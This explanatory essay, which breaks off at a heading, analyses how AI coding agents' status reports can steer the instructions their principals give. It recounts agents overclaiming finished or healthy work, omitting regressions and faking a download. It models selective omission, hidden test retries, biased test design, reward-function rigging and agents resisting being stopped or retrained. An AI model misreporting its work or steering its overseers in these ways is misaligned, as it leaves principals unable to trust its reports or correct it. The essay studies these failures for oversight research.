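# How an AI agent's reports shape the instructions it later receives

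## What does it mean for an agent's reports to shape its instructions?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by reading files, running commands, calling other programs and using the results to choose what to do next. The people who direct agents seldom watch every step. A developer may hand over a job, later read a few paragraphs about the work, and use them to decide what the agent should do next. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations between developers and coding agents, observes that the agent's account often becomes the main record of what has changed, both for the developer and for any later agent that takes up the work. The agent therefore supplies much of the evidence that someone else uses to choose its next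 instruction, and if its account is biased or incomplete, it can influence its own instructions while obeying every one of them.

The principal is the party whose instructions the agent is meant to follow. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as the person, organisation or authorised role on whose behalf the agent acts and to whom it stays answerable. The principal can also be a supervising AI system. In large jobs, one agent often divides the work among subagents and reads the summaries they send back, acting as their principal. A report is anything the agent tells the principal about the situation. An instruction is whatever the principal next tells the agent to do, including a decision to stop it, correct it, retrain it or widen its permissions. The reporting loop is the cycle in which a report changes the principal's beliefs, those beliefs produce an instruction,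 and the instruction sets the agent's next task.

### Once round the loop

Take a plugin that either starts properly or hangs. That is the state of the world. The agent observes part of the state, through tests, logs and files, and writes a report. The principal reads the report and forms a belief, which may match the report word for word or may be more guarded. She then gives the instruction that looks best in the light of that belief. The agent acts on it, and its action leaves the world in a new state, from which the next turn begins. In symbols:

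state → observation → report → belief → instruction → action → new state

Information can be lost or distorted at any step before the instruction. The agent may see too little of the state, it may report something other than what it saw, or the principal may read too much into the report. Obedience concerns only the step from instruction to action, so an auditor who checked only whether the agent did as the principal told it would find no fault with an obedient agent whose every report was false.

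The plugin comes from a case that Yang and colleagues examined. An agent rebuilt it and tested its start-up with a mock client, a stand-in for the program that would use it. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", although the test had not involved the real program's services. The user immediately tried again, and the plugin hung.

That loop was short because the user could check the claim himself within seconds, but others run longer. In another case from the same collection, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the health result came from an older version of the code, and the new build had not yet started. A principal who believed the report would have moved on to the next job with the fix missing from the running system. Anyone who took over the project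 later would probably also have read the report without retracing the work behind it.

### A build that may not be sound

A small numerical example shows how much a report can affect the next instruction. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), an economics paper, describes a prosecutor who presents the results of an investigation to a judge. Our example has the same structure, with an agent as the prosecutor and a principal as the judge. The agent has produced a software build that is sound with probability 0.3, and the principal knows this probability. She can say "continue" or "stop and repair". She makes a mistake if she continues with an unsound build or stops for a sound one.

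Write p for her belief that the build is sound. If a wrong "continue" costs her c and a wrong "stop" costs her k, then continuing has an expected cost of (1 − p)c and stopping an expected cost of pk. She does better to continue when p is at least c/(c + k). In the example the two mistakes cost the same, so the threshold is one half. (If shipping a bad build cost four times as much as a needless repair, she would want to be 80% sure.)

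If the agent reports nothing, her belief stays at 0.3, below the threshold, so she always says "stop" and is right 70% of the time. If the agent knows whether the build is sound and reports it accurately, she says "continue" in the 30% of cases where the build is sound and "stop" in the rest, so she is always right.

Suppose that the agent always reports "sound", and that the principal is naive, meaning that she believes reports without considering how the agent chose them. She always says "continue" and is right 30% of the time, which is much worse than if she had heard nothing. The agent obeys her every time, but in the other 70% of cases it keeps building on faulty work because its own report led her to tell it to continue.

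The damage depends on what the principal knows as well as on what the agent reports. If she knew that the agent reports "sound" whatever it finds, she would learn nothing from the report. Her belief would stay at 0.3, and she would again say "stop" and be right 70% of the time.

The accurate agent changes the principal's instructions too. In 30% of cases its report turns a "stop" into a "continue". If reports could never change what she says next, they would be of no practical use to her. Designers of agents want this kind of influence. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for the design of agents, asks that an agent show its status so that the user can understand the situation or take back control. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further. Corrigibility is the disposition to leave a principal able to correct the agent, and to help her do it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI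 installs a new algorithm for a company's manufacturing robots, as instructed, then tells the principal that the gain in efficiency may come with more defects and gives her data on both. She may well reverse her decision as a result. If the agent had kept quiet to avoid influencing her, she would have been less able to correct it. An agent is therefore not at fault merely because its report changed an instruction.

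### What a report can leave out

An agent's questions and requests for permission are also reports. The principal learns something about the situation from them, if only from what the agent chose to raise.

| Form | In the build example | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Status update | "The build is finished and the tests pass." | Which tests ran, on which version, and what remains untested |
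| Summary | One paragraph on ten hours of work | Failed attempts, and results that point the other way |
| List of options | "Ship now, or delay a week for a full audit." | A choice the principal would have preferred, such as a one-day repair |
| Question | "Shall I speed up the start-up time next?" | A more urgent problem that she does not know to ask about |
| Permission request | "May I have write access to the live server?" | What else the access would allow, and whether less would do |
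| Label | "Sound", "passed", "low risk" | The grounds for the verdict, and how doubtful it is |

Labels lose the most information because they are short. In one of the cases from Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered the output of a code checker down to a single line and reported "All clean". That line showed that the check had run, but not that it had found no errors, and a later check found a formatting error. Summaries have more room but can still omit the item that matters. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents on building and improving other agents, and compared their final reports with the record of their work. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, left out four regressions (results that had become worse) that it had recorded for the version it delivered.

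A principal who reads such a summary won't know to ask about the regressions, because nothing in it suggests there were any. A selective report, which contains only true statements but omits facts that would change the principal's decision, can be enough to cause this.

### Three causes of a wrong report

Suppose an agent reports "sound" for every build, whether or not the build is sound. This could happen in at least three ways. The agent's test might be broken and pass everything, so that the agent is honestly mistaken. Training might have given the agent a habit of ending on good news, with no aim behind the habit. Or the agent might report "sound" so that it will be allowed to continue. Only this last case is steering, which means producing a report because of the instruction it will bring about, rather than because the report is accurate and relevant. The naive principal gives the same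 instruction in all three cases and is wrong equally often.

Research on human organisations had already drawn part of this distinction. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) models project managers who misjudge how their project is going and also shade what they report. It calls the misjudgement "error", the shading "bias" and the two together "distortion", and finds that the amount of bias heavily influences the size of the distortion. Outsiders may find error and bias hard to tell apart. In late March 2013, a consulting firm gave a clear warning about HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, which failed at its launch that October. Some lawmakers said that Congress had been told as late as September that the project was on track, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*. They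 accused the contractors and the administration of withholding information. A sincere misjudgement by someone lower in the reporting chain would have looked much the same to Congress.

For AI agents, it helps to divide "bias" again, into habit and steering. Some mistakes look like plain error. One agent in the collection of Yang and colleagues added four files to a list of six and reported that there were now fourteen, with no obvious gain to itself. Habit better explains much of the behaviour in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes agents that oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. The piece tentatively attributes this to a jumble of drives and heuristics that did well in training, mainly because graders cannot easily check hard tasks, rather than to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage.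 When asked directly whether it completed the instructions, such an agent typically admits at once that it did not. The evidence is mostly one person's experience with two Claude models on unusually hard work, and the piece calls its diagnosis speculative. Still, it gives a coherent account of how an agent could mislead people without wanting anything in particular from them.

Honest errors should sometimes overstate an agent's progress and sometimes understate it, at least if nothing in its tests favours one direction. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Nine is a small number, but the errors do not look random. A lean towards good news fits habit as well as it fits steering.

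The cause matters because the remedies differ. A better test fixes the agent with the broken one but not the agent with the cheerful habit, which needs different training or a principal who has learned how far to discount its optimism. Both remedies can fail against steering. A better test gives the agent more knowledge to withhold, and a principal who starts to discount the word "sound" gives it a reason to find a more convincing word. A remedy for steering has to make the principal less dependent on what the agent tells her or address the agent's reason for wanting "continue". As Yudkowsky points out in *User manipulation*, an instruction-following AI will by default forecast more success where its instructions are easier.

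### When does an agent steer?

A report can fairly be called steering only if it differs from what the agent knows, the principal relies on it, and the agent produced it because of the instruction it would lead to.

Departure is the easiest to check because agents leave records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final responses after reviewing sets of files with logs of what they had opened. When an agent had missed files, the response counted as an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an omission if it didn't mention the gap, and an explicit overclaim if it claimed to have read everything. This classification doesn't require guessing the agent's intent. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison and treats a report as suspect when it describes more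 success toward the goal than the agent's actions achieved. In its standard example, the download tool doesn't work, and the agent writes the missing document itself and reports a successful download. That is hard to attribute to ignorance, but it doesn't show what the agent was trying to achieve.

We can describe what an agent "knows" by how it behaves, without claiming anything about an inner life. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) say that an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false.

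Reliance is a fact about the principal. She relies on a report if she would have given a different instruction had the report been different. The naive principal would have, but the one who has stopped listening would not, so an agent can only try to shape her instructions.

The link to the agent's reasons is the hard one to establish. Showing that the agent had an incentive is not enough. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system can have an incentive to influence people and never act on it, for instance because it had too little training to discover the opportunity. We need a way to tell whether the agent made the report in order to get the instruction or the instruction was a by-product. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) provide a test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some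 other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want the fire if he were guaranteed the money without it, but he would want it as much as before if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but did not intend to destroy the car.

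For the build, this means guaranteeing the agent that the principal will say "continue" whatever it reports. If an accurate report would then serve the agent just as well as "sound", it gave the false report to get that instruction. If "sound" would still serve it better, perhaps because a grader scores cheerful endings higher, it had some other reason.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy game. A signaller is either weak or strong, and it can defend or retreat. Its opponent sees the move and attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for making the move that suits its type, which for a weak signaller is to retreat. A weak signaller that honestly retreats is attacked and gets 1 point, while one that defends passes for strong and gets 2. If the opponent never attacks, retreating earns 3 points and defending still earns 2.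 A weak signaller therefore benefits from appearing strong only because its move affects the opponent's decision.

Real agents may have more than one reason for a report, and then the simple version of the test can give the wrong answer. An agent might report "sound" both to please a grader and to get "continue", when either reason alone would be enough. If it is guaranteed "continue", it will still report "sound" for the grade, so the instruction looks irrelevant even though it was one of the two motives. Ward and colleagues instead guarantee several outcomes together. They look for a set with no unnecessary outcomes that makes the alternative action just as good, and they count every outcome in such a set as intended.

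## Why would an agent that follows instructions try to influence them?

An agent that aims only to carry out its principal's instructions can still have a reason to steer her, because some instructions are easier than others and its reports affect which ones it receives. Yudkowsky warned that agents would do this by default unless designers specifically prevented it. His one-paragraph note *User maximization* (2016) traces the problem to the agent's objective. In his example, an agent chooses its policy, meaning its whole way of acting, to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. The agent has to do the job as it stands if the calculation treats the instructions as fixed, but if it treats them as a variable that the policy can affect, the designer has in effect told the agent to get easier instructions.

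One can write the agent's objective as a sum over the instructions i that the principal might give:

P(success) = Σ P(she gives i) × P(the agent succeeds at i)

An agent can succeed more often by doing better work. Its reports can also raise its success rate by making the user more likely to give instructions at which it usually succeeds, and the agent gets the same credit either way.

In the earlier example, the build is sound with probability 0.3 and the principal is naive. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time when she tells it to continue but only 60% when she tells it to repair. If it reports accurately, its chance of success is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. If it always reports "sound", its chance rises to 0.9, a gain of 21 percentage points, though it hasn't improved at either job. To reach 90% with accurate reports, it would have to raise its success rate on repairs from 60%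 to 90%.

"Success" here means only that the agent did what she told it to do, so an agent that adds a feature to an unsound build on her instruction has succeeded.

### Which way the reports lean

The incentive can also favour bad news. Suppose the repair is routine and the agent succeeds at it 95% of the time, while continuing means writing a difficult new component, at which it succeeds half the time. Accurate reports now give it a success rate of 81.5%, and always reporting "unsound" gives it 95%. An agent scored on completion would then have a reason to report sound builds as unsound.

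An agent scored on its principal's approval has a different reason to shade its reports, because she will usually be more pleased to hear that the work is going well. The agent doesn't need to care what she tells it to do next, so its rosy report isn't an attempt to steer her. The report still affects her next instruction, which will be just as wrong as if the agent had intended to influence it. If her approval at the end of the week also depends on how the next job turns out, the agent has a reason to influence that instruction as well as a reason to please her now.

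An agent may also have an aim of its own. Suppose it wants the company to adopt a particular database. It then has a reason to describe every fault of the present database and to mention the cost of moving only briefly. It has no reason to distort its reports on other subjects, so a principal who checked a random sample might well conclude that the agent was unusually reliable. Its reports on the database could be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on which would move her towards the switch. A check for excessive optimism would catch the approval-seeking agent but could miss this one.

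### Decisions about the agent itself

An agent's success can depend more on decisions to stop it, retrain it or widen its permissions than on any single task. Gaining write access might make every later job easier, while being stopped leaves the current job unfinished.

Fixing the instruction in advance removes only part of an agent's incentive to influence its principal. Suppose the principal told the agent this morning to finish a feature, and nothing she says later will change what the agent counts as success. The agent can no longer gain by getting her to set an easier task. But it still fails if she calls off the work at noon, so it has a reason to hide anything that would make her do that. Yudkowsky makes the general point that if an AI has a goal that involves dealing with its programmers or users, it has by default a reason to influence them to achieve that goal. An AI that wanted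 to improve itself would also want its programmers not to interfere.

A working off switch gives limited protection against an agent that influences its instructions. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Max Harms distinguishes an agent that people can shut down from a corrigible one, because the first might still manipulate them. An agent might stop when its principal tells it to, yet supply most of the evidence she uses to decide whether to stop it. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, a forum post, applies the same reasoning to an AI that must do whatever its principal says. Without acting against her wishes, the AI can shape them until her instructions match what it would have done anyway. This argument assumes that the agent has its own preferences about what to do. An agent scored on completing tasks has a motive even without such preferences, because easier instructions help it score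 well.

An agent might even want to be stopped. If it is scored on the share of attempted jobs it finishes, and cancelled jobs don't count, it would rather have the principal cancel a job that is going badly, so it has a reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

Retraining is a special case because it can change the goal the agent uses to judge its success. An agent that can influence its retraining may be able to get an easier goal, not just an easier task.

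### An agent that learns its goal as it works

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem mathematically. The agent doesn't know its goal at the start. It learns from its actions and observations which reward function it should maximise. A reward function gives a score to each complete history of actions and observations. "Online" means that the agent pursues its goal while still learning what the goal is. The agent can therefore try to change the human feedback that it learns its goal from.

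If π is the agent's policy, h a complete history and R a reward function, the agent maximises

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process settles on R after history h. The agent's actions affect the history, which affects both the agent's score and which function is used to calculate it. The agent can therefore score well either by performing better or by ending up with a goal that is easier to meet.

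A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the probability-weighted average of the goals it may learn. It is unriggable if that average is the same for every policy, at every stage. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent can discover the goal but not control it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what that function is. If it is told instead to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the contents itself.

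The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer, either "banker" or "doctor", as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the child scores 10 after learning the banker's reward function and 1 after learning the doctor's. Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | The process is |
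|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree; both answers are equally likely | Even chance of each career | Even chance, and the same answer she would have given | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Even chance of each career | Even chance, but perhaps a different answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker, scoring 10 | Doctor, scoring 1 | Riggable |

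If the parents agree, the right career is settled before the child asks, and the child can learn it from either of them. But if the child already knows that they would give different answers, and what those answers are, it learns nothing by asking, and its choice of which parent to ask determines the career. An agent that maximises its score will ask the mother because her answer leads to a higher score.

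When the parents are independent, the child's choice of which parent to ask still partly determines its goal, though this is less obvious. The chances are even whichever parent it asks, so the expected score is 5.5 and the child cannot push the result towards banking on average. But suppose that the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking only revealed a fact about the world, the right career would be the same whichever parent the child asked. Instead, the child becomes certain of banking if it asks the mother and of medicine if it asks the father, although it can't tell in advance which choice would lead to which goal.

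Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average goals, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart's goals can be odd. In the example of the independent parents, if both would say "banker", the goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If they would disagree, the goal is half of each reward. A child who has heard only the mother say "banker" doesn't know which of these worlds it is in, and the average of the two goals is exactly the banker's reward. Because the averages match, both processes have the same best policy. So if an agent with an unriggable process behaves badly, an agent with the uninfluenceable counterpart will behave equally badly.

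### Losing at chess on purpose

In the paper's example of such behaviour, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its side. If the coin lands heads, it plays white and its goal is for white to win. If it lands tails, it plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that it would play white and want black to win, or the reverse. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and deliberately loses.

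The average stays the same because the agent changes only which goal goes with which side. Something similar could happen with reports. Suppose an agent produces a hundred builds, of which thirty are sound, and reports "sound" exactly thirty times. The principal says "continue" as often as she should, so checking only how often the agent reports "sound" would not reveal a problem. But if the agent gives those reports for thirty unsound builds that happen to be easy to continue, she wrongly continues those thirty and wrongly stops the thirty sound ones. She is right about 40 of the hundred builds. Without any reports, she could have been right about 70 by stopping every build.

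### A loss under every goal

A rigging agent may also accept an outcome that is worse by the standard of every goal it might learn. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking the mother loses the child a point, whichever career it ends up with, a future banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a future doctor gets 0 instead of 1. The child still asks her, because it compares the 9 points it will get as a banker with the 1 point it would get as a doctor.

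This is a mistake by the standard of either career. It looks worthwhile only because the agent compares scores across two goals while its own action decides which goal applies. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with the best policy for an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. A riggable process does not always lead to one, but for every riggable process, some relabelling of the possible rewards would make the best policy include one.

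An agent might spend an afternoon preparing a misleading summary for its principal. Whether she wanted a repair or a new feature, she would get more from that afternoon if the agent spent it on the work. The agent may still find the summary worth its time if it leads her to ask for the easier of the two.

The paper also reports experiments with simple learning agents on a small grid. An agent could walk to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and could first visit either parent to learn which goal was correct. Each step reduced its score by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent learned to visit the mother before collecting the money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the banker goal, but that goal applied only after the agent had asked her. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not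 to ask. Without an answer, its goal was an even mixture of the two careers, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by that mixture. Under the doctor goal, which either parent would have given it, the same behavior scored −0.1.

An agent can behave in both ways toward its principal. If it needs approval for a risky change, it can ask whichever manager will say yes, even if it already knows her answer. If it expects to be told "stop" when it mentions a failed test, it has a reason not to mention it. Like the child choosing which parent's opinion will count, the agent can do either without making a false statement, because it chooses which facts and questions reach the person who instructs it. An agent can also supply the answer to its own question. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password but gains, indirectly, when the user enters it correctly,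 so it has a motive to reveal the password to the user.

One paper concludes that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", meaning that the agent can steer what it learns. Most work with agents fits this description, since principals revise their instructions as reports come in. Designers can try to remove the incentive, for example by tying the goal to what the principal would have said had the agent never existed. The result rests on the strong assumptions that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and picks the best policy. It doesn't establish whether training leads a real agent to act on the incentive.

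### The principal's own preference

The principal presumably doesn't want her agent to steer her. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this preference can provide most of the protection against being steered. His *Corrigibility* (2017) describes an act-based agent, which acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preferences about how it should behave. When she presses the off button, it turns off because she wants it to, so its designers don't need to make being off exactly as attractive to it as staying on. For the same reason, it would tell her what she wants to know and not mislead her.

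An agent that acts on its overseer's preferences has to predict them, and its predictions may be wrong. Christiano argues that her preference not to be misled is easy to predict. An agent doesn't need an accurate model of a person to guess that she objects to lies. If it is considering a report because the report would mislead her, it already knows enough to see that she would object. He thinks that recognising a deception is easier than devising one, and that more capable agents should become better at predicting the objection. He also expects mistakes to shrink over time. An agent with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still tell that she would like it to have a better one, so it will help her correct it. He calls this a "basin of attraction", meaning that agents that start close enough to the right behaviour move towards it.

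In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) draws on a discussion by Abram Demski to explain why submitting an agent's plans to a person's present judgement might prevent deception. An agent that tries to get a high rating from her has a reason to deceive her, since she may rate it highly if deceived. An agent that submits each plan to her present judgement doesn't have that reason. Suppose an agent plans to report "sound" for a build that failed its tests, so that its principal will say "continue". If she judges the plan after it has worked, she will be pleased, because it has made her think the build is sound. If she could read the plan before the agent acted, she would reject it.

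Byrnes finds something similar in people. In one example, Alex takes pride in his honesty and admires Hugh, who also values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest, because as soon as he considers doing so, he imagines Hugh being appalled. That would weigh against the trick even if Alex were sure it would work. The example shows that a capable mind can care about someone's approval without treating every way of getting it as equally good. Byrnes does not claim to know how to build an AI with this trait.

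The argument also applies to an agent that follows instructions, as long as it aims to do what its principal currently wants. Changing what she wants does not satisfy her current wants, and one of those is that the agent should not manipulate her. She can make this a standing instruction. Before she gives the agent any work, she can also ask what it understands by "manipulate" and correct its answer if it is only roughly right. An agent that instead tries to fulfil as many instructions as possible, whatever they turn out to be, has the objective that Yudkowsky warned about.

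### How well must the agent know what she objects to?

Christiano limits his argument mainly to situations like those in the agent's training. He grants that learned corrigibility doesn't give adequate protection if the learning fails in other situations. Byrnes adds that no human could judge every plan an advanced AI considers, since there might be billions or trillions of them. Designers would need a learned substitute for human judgement, and the substitute may decide differently than the person would have. The person may also know too little to judge a plan. For example, a principal who doesn't understand what a test measures can't easily tell whether leaving out its result would mislead her.

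A small extension of the build example shows where errors would matter. Steering raised the agent's chance of success by 0.21. Suppose the agent also treats steering as a loss of 1, as bad as turning a certain success into a certain failure. Let q be its estimate of the probability that the principal would object to a report as steering. The agent then refrains whenever q is greater than 0.21. For a flat lie, q should be close to 1, so even a poor model of her would be enough to make the agent refrain, which supports Christiano. But if the agent omits one test among forty, it might estimate q at only 0.1. It would then leave the test out, although the effect on her instruction could be the same as that of a lie.

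This agent weighs her objection against its own success. Christiano's agent wouldn't, because it pursues success only as far as she wants it to. It would still have to decide whether she would object to the omission.

### What counts as manipulation?

For some influences, it is unclear what the person being influenced should object to. In *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), a valet brings family photograph albums to an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by putting flattering pictures of him on top, which is plainly manipulative. A representative selection would be better, and it would be better still to ask the billionaire what he wants to base his decision on and choose pictures relevant to that.

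But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. It is hard to say whether the valet should coax him, or should choose pictures for flattery if the billionaire never admits it. In another version, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity and asks for help working out what makes a charity good. The helper could stress administrative costs, health or animal welfare, and each would fit the billionaire's vague initial ideas. Any answer will shape what he asks for next, and he has no settled view to check it against.

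Armstrong concludes that a list of forbidden methods is not enough. An AI could learn to avoid threats, tricks and slanted information and still lead a person to the same conclusion through an hour of pleasant conversation. He thinks corrigibility must therefore refer to outcomes, comparing what the person came to believe or value with some ideal version of what they should have. To make that comparison, the AI would have to work out what people truly value, which is most of the problem corrigibility was meant to avoid.

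In the discussion that followed, Christiano proposed looking at what the AI is trying to do. The user can ask it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it says it wants the user to believe something, the user can tell it to stop. If it hides its purpose, further questions should expose an inconsistency unless it tells an elaborate set of lies. Christiano thinks the difference between an AI that behaves corrigibly and one that maintains such a deception is clear enough to base a definition on.

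Rohin Shah, another participant, applied the idea to the charity case. In his view, the AI is not corrigible if it steers the billionaire towards administrative costs because charities would then be easier for it to evaluate, but it is corrigible if it brings up those costs because it has noticed that he is frugal. The first motive is the one Yudkowsky predicted, and the AI could say the same thing to the billionaire in both cases.

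Armstrong doubted that questions would reliably reveal the motive, because an AI can mislead with true answers. If asked about its purpose, the valet could say that it was trying, as programmed, to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. That answer would be true but reveal nothing about the order of the photographs.

Wei Dai raised a harder case, in which the AI has no bad motive. It openly tells its user that he should consider changing his mind about something, offers to set out the arguments on both sides, and answers every question honestly. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and because it tries to present the arguments clearly, they are very persuasive. The user ends up convinced of something false. Dai noted that this could happen with a fact or a strategy as easily as with a moral value.

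Dai also asked whose preferences the AI should serve once it has changed the user's. Christiano replied that it must serve the user's current preferences, since otherwise there would be no basin of attraction. Dai objected that the AI can then move the basin. If it has convinced the user of something mistaken, a faithful AI will serve the mistaken user, and nothing corrects either of them. Christiano accepted that corrigibility does not solve this problem, but regarded the problem as separate and less urgent.

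### Where the disagreement lies

Yudkowsky and Christiano describe agents with different objectives, and each man's argument is plausible for the agent he describes. An agent that maximises its success at whatever instructions it receives has a reason to influence them. It would lack this reason if it instead judged its reports by what the principal would think of them now if she knew why it had chosen them. Much of the disagreement is about which kind of agent developers will produce. They may intend the second kind, but training that rewards finished tasks and satisfied users can also reward an agent for successfully steering its instructions, unless someone notices.

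The other question is whether an agent's aversion to steering would cover the cases that are hardest to recognise. Christiano's argument is strongest for lies and for reports that the agent chooses because they mislead. It is weaker for the order of the photographs or one omitted test among forty, where the principal might not have decided what she would object to. It is weakest for Dai's honest adviser, which can still lead her to give the wrong instruction even though it has no hidden purpose for her questions to uncover.

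## How can a report steer a decision without saying anything false?

An agent that ran forty tests can leave out the one that failed without telling its principal anything false. Economists have studied this kind of influence since the early 1980s, using models in which one party has information and another has to act on it. In some models, the informed party can lie. In others, it can withhold evidence but not fake it, or it must honestly report the results of a test it designed. The models also differ in how much the other party knows about the informed party's methods, which can matter more than whether the informed party can lie.

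### Three tests and one pass

In the running example, 30% of builds are sound, and the principal needs to be at least 50% sure that a build is sound before continuing. Suppose the agent has a start-up test that sound builds always pass and faulty builds pass with probability 0.4, independently each time, perhaps because the fault shows up only when the server is busy.

If the agent runs the test once and reports the result, a build passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. After a pass, the build is sound with probability 0.3/0.58, or about 52%, so the principal continues.

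Now suppose the agent runs the test up to three times, stops at the first pass and reports, "The build passed the start-up test." The report is true, but a faulty build fails all three runs only 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, so it gets a pass in 78% of cases instead of 40%. The probability that a build with a reported pass is sound falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.784), or about 35%, so the principal should stop. A naive principal, who assumes the agent ran one test, still computes 52% and continues. She gives the right instruction for 45% of builds, compared with 70% if she had received no report.

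Even a single hidden retry would lower the true figure to 40%. The agent could easily have run the test three times on every build and reported all the results. She would then have been right 96% of the time, because only 6% of faulty builds pass three times in a row.

An agent can do this innocently. Some software tests occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the code. An agent may rerun such a test until it passes, believing that the failures were noise, but the principal's calculation will still be wrong.

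### A principal who knows the rule

Hidden retries stop working once the principal knows about them, because she works out the 35% herself and says "stop". Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a report can still steer her. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate and must then report what he finds honestly. The judge knows exactly how he chose to investigate.

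For the build, this means that the agent designs the test. Suppose it wants to hear "continue" as often as possible. A test that every build passes would be useless to it, because a pass would leave the principal's belief at 0.3. It does better with a test that passes every sound build and as many faulty ones as it can get away with. If a share x of faulty builds pass, her belief after a pass is

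0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

which equals one half when x is 3/7. Builds then pass 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of the time, and she continues with all of them. With a perfect test, she would have continued with only 30%. The agent has doubled its share of "continue" using only true reports, each of which she interpreted correctly.

Her beliefs are also correct on average. She is 50% confident in the build 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time she learns of a failure and knows the build is faulty. Her average confidence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is where it started. The average stays the same for anyone who updates correctly, so the agent cannot raise it and can only choose how her beliefs spread around it. The agent makes the good news just good enough for her to continue and the bad news as bad as possible, since she will stop after a failure anyway.

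She gains nothing from the arrangement. In a hundred builds, she is right about the 30 sound ones and 40 of the 70 faulty ones, which is no better than saying "stop" every time.

| What the agent does | What the principal believes about its method | Faulty builds she continues with | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | – | 0% | 70% |
| Runs one test and reports the result | Correct | 40% | 72% |
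| Runs up to three tests and reports one pass | Thinks it ran one test | 78% | 45% |
| Runs up to three tests and reports one pass | Correct | 0% | 70% |
| Runs three tests and reports all the results | Correct | 6% | 96% |
| Designs a test that 3/7 of faulty builds pass | Correct | 43% | 70% |

She could do better by holding out for stronger evidence. Suppose she announces that she will continue only if she is 80% sure, although her own interests would justify continuing at 50%. The agent must then offer a stricter test, which only 3/28 of faulty builds pass, and she will be right 92.5% of the time. Keeping her word is difficult, because if the agent offers a test that leaves her 60% sure, continuing is the better choice at that moment, and the agent may guess that she will give in.

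The calculation also assumes commitment, meaning that the agent fixes its reporting rule in advance and follows it whatever the result. If the agent could see the result before deciding what to say, it would say "passed" every time, and she would know this and ignore the report.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this kind of model to an AI that reports on many yes-or-no facts at once. In a build with several modules, for example, the principal wants to classify as many as possible correctly, and the agent wants her to classify as many as possible as sound. If the modules are independent, the agent can treat each one like the single build above, and she again gains nothing. If faults tend to occur together, information about one module is also information about the others, and she may gain from a report that the agent designed only to serve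 its own goal. Yachbes and Tardos prove that such a report can close at most half the gap between her score without it and a perfect score. In one of their examples, with six related facts, her score rises by about a quarter.

### Vague words

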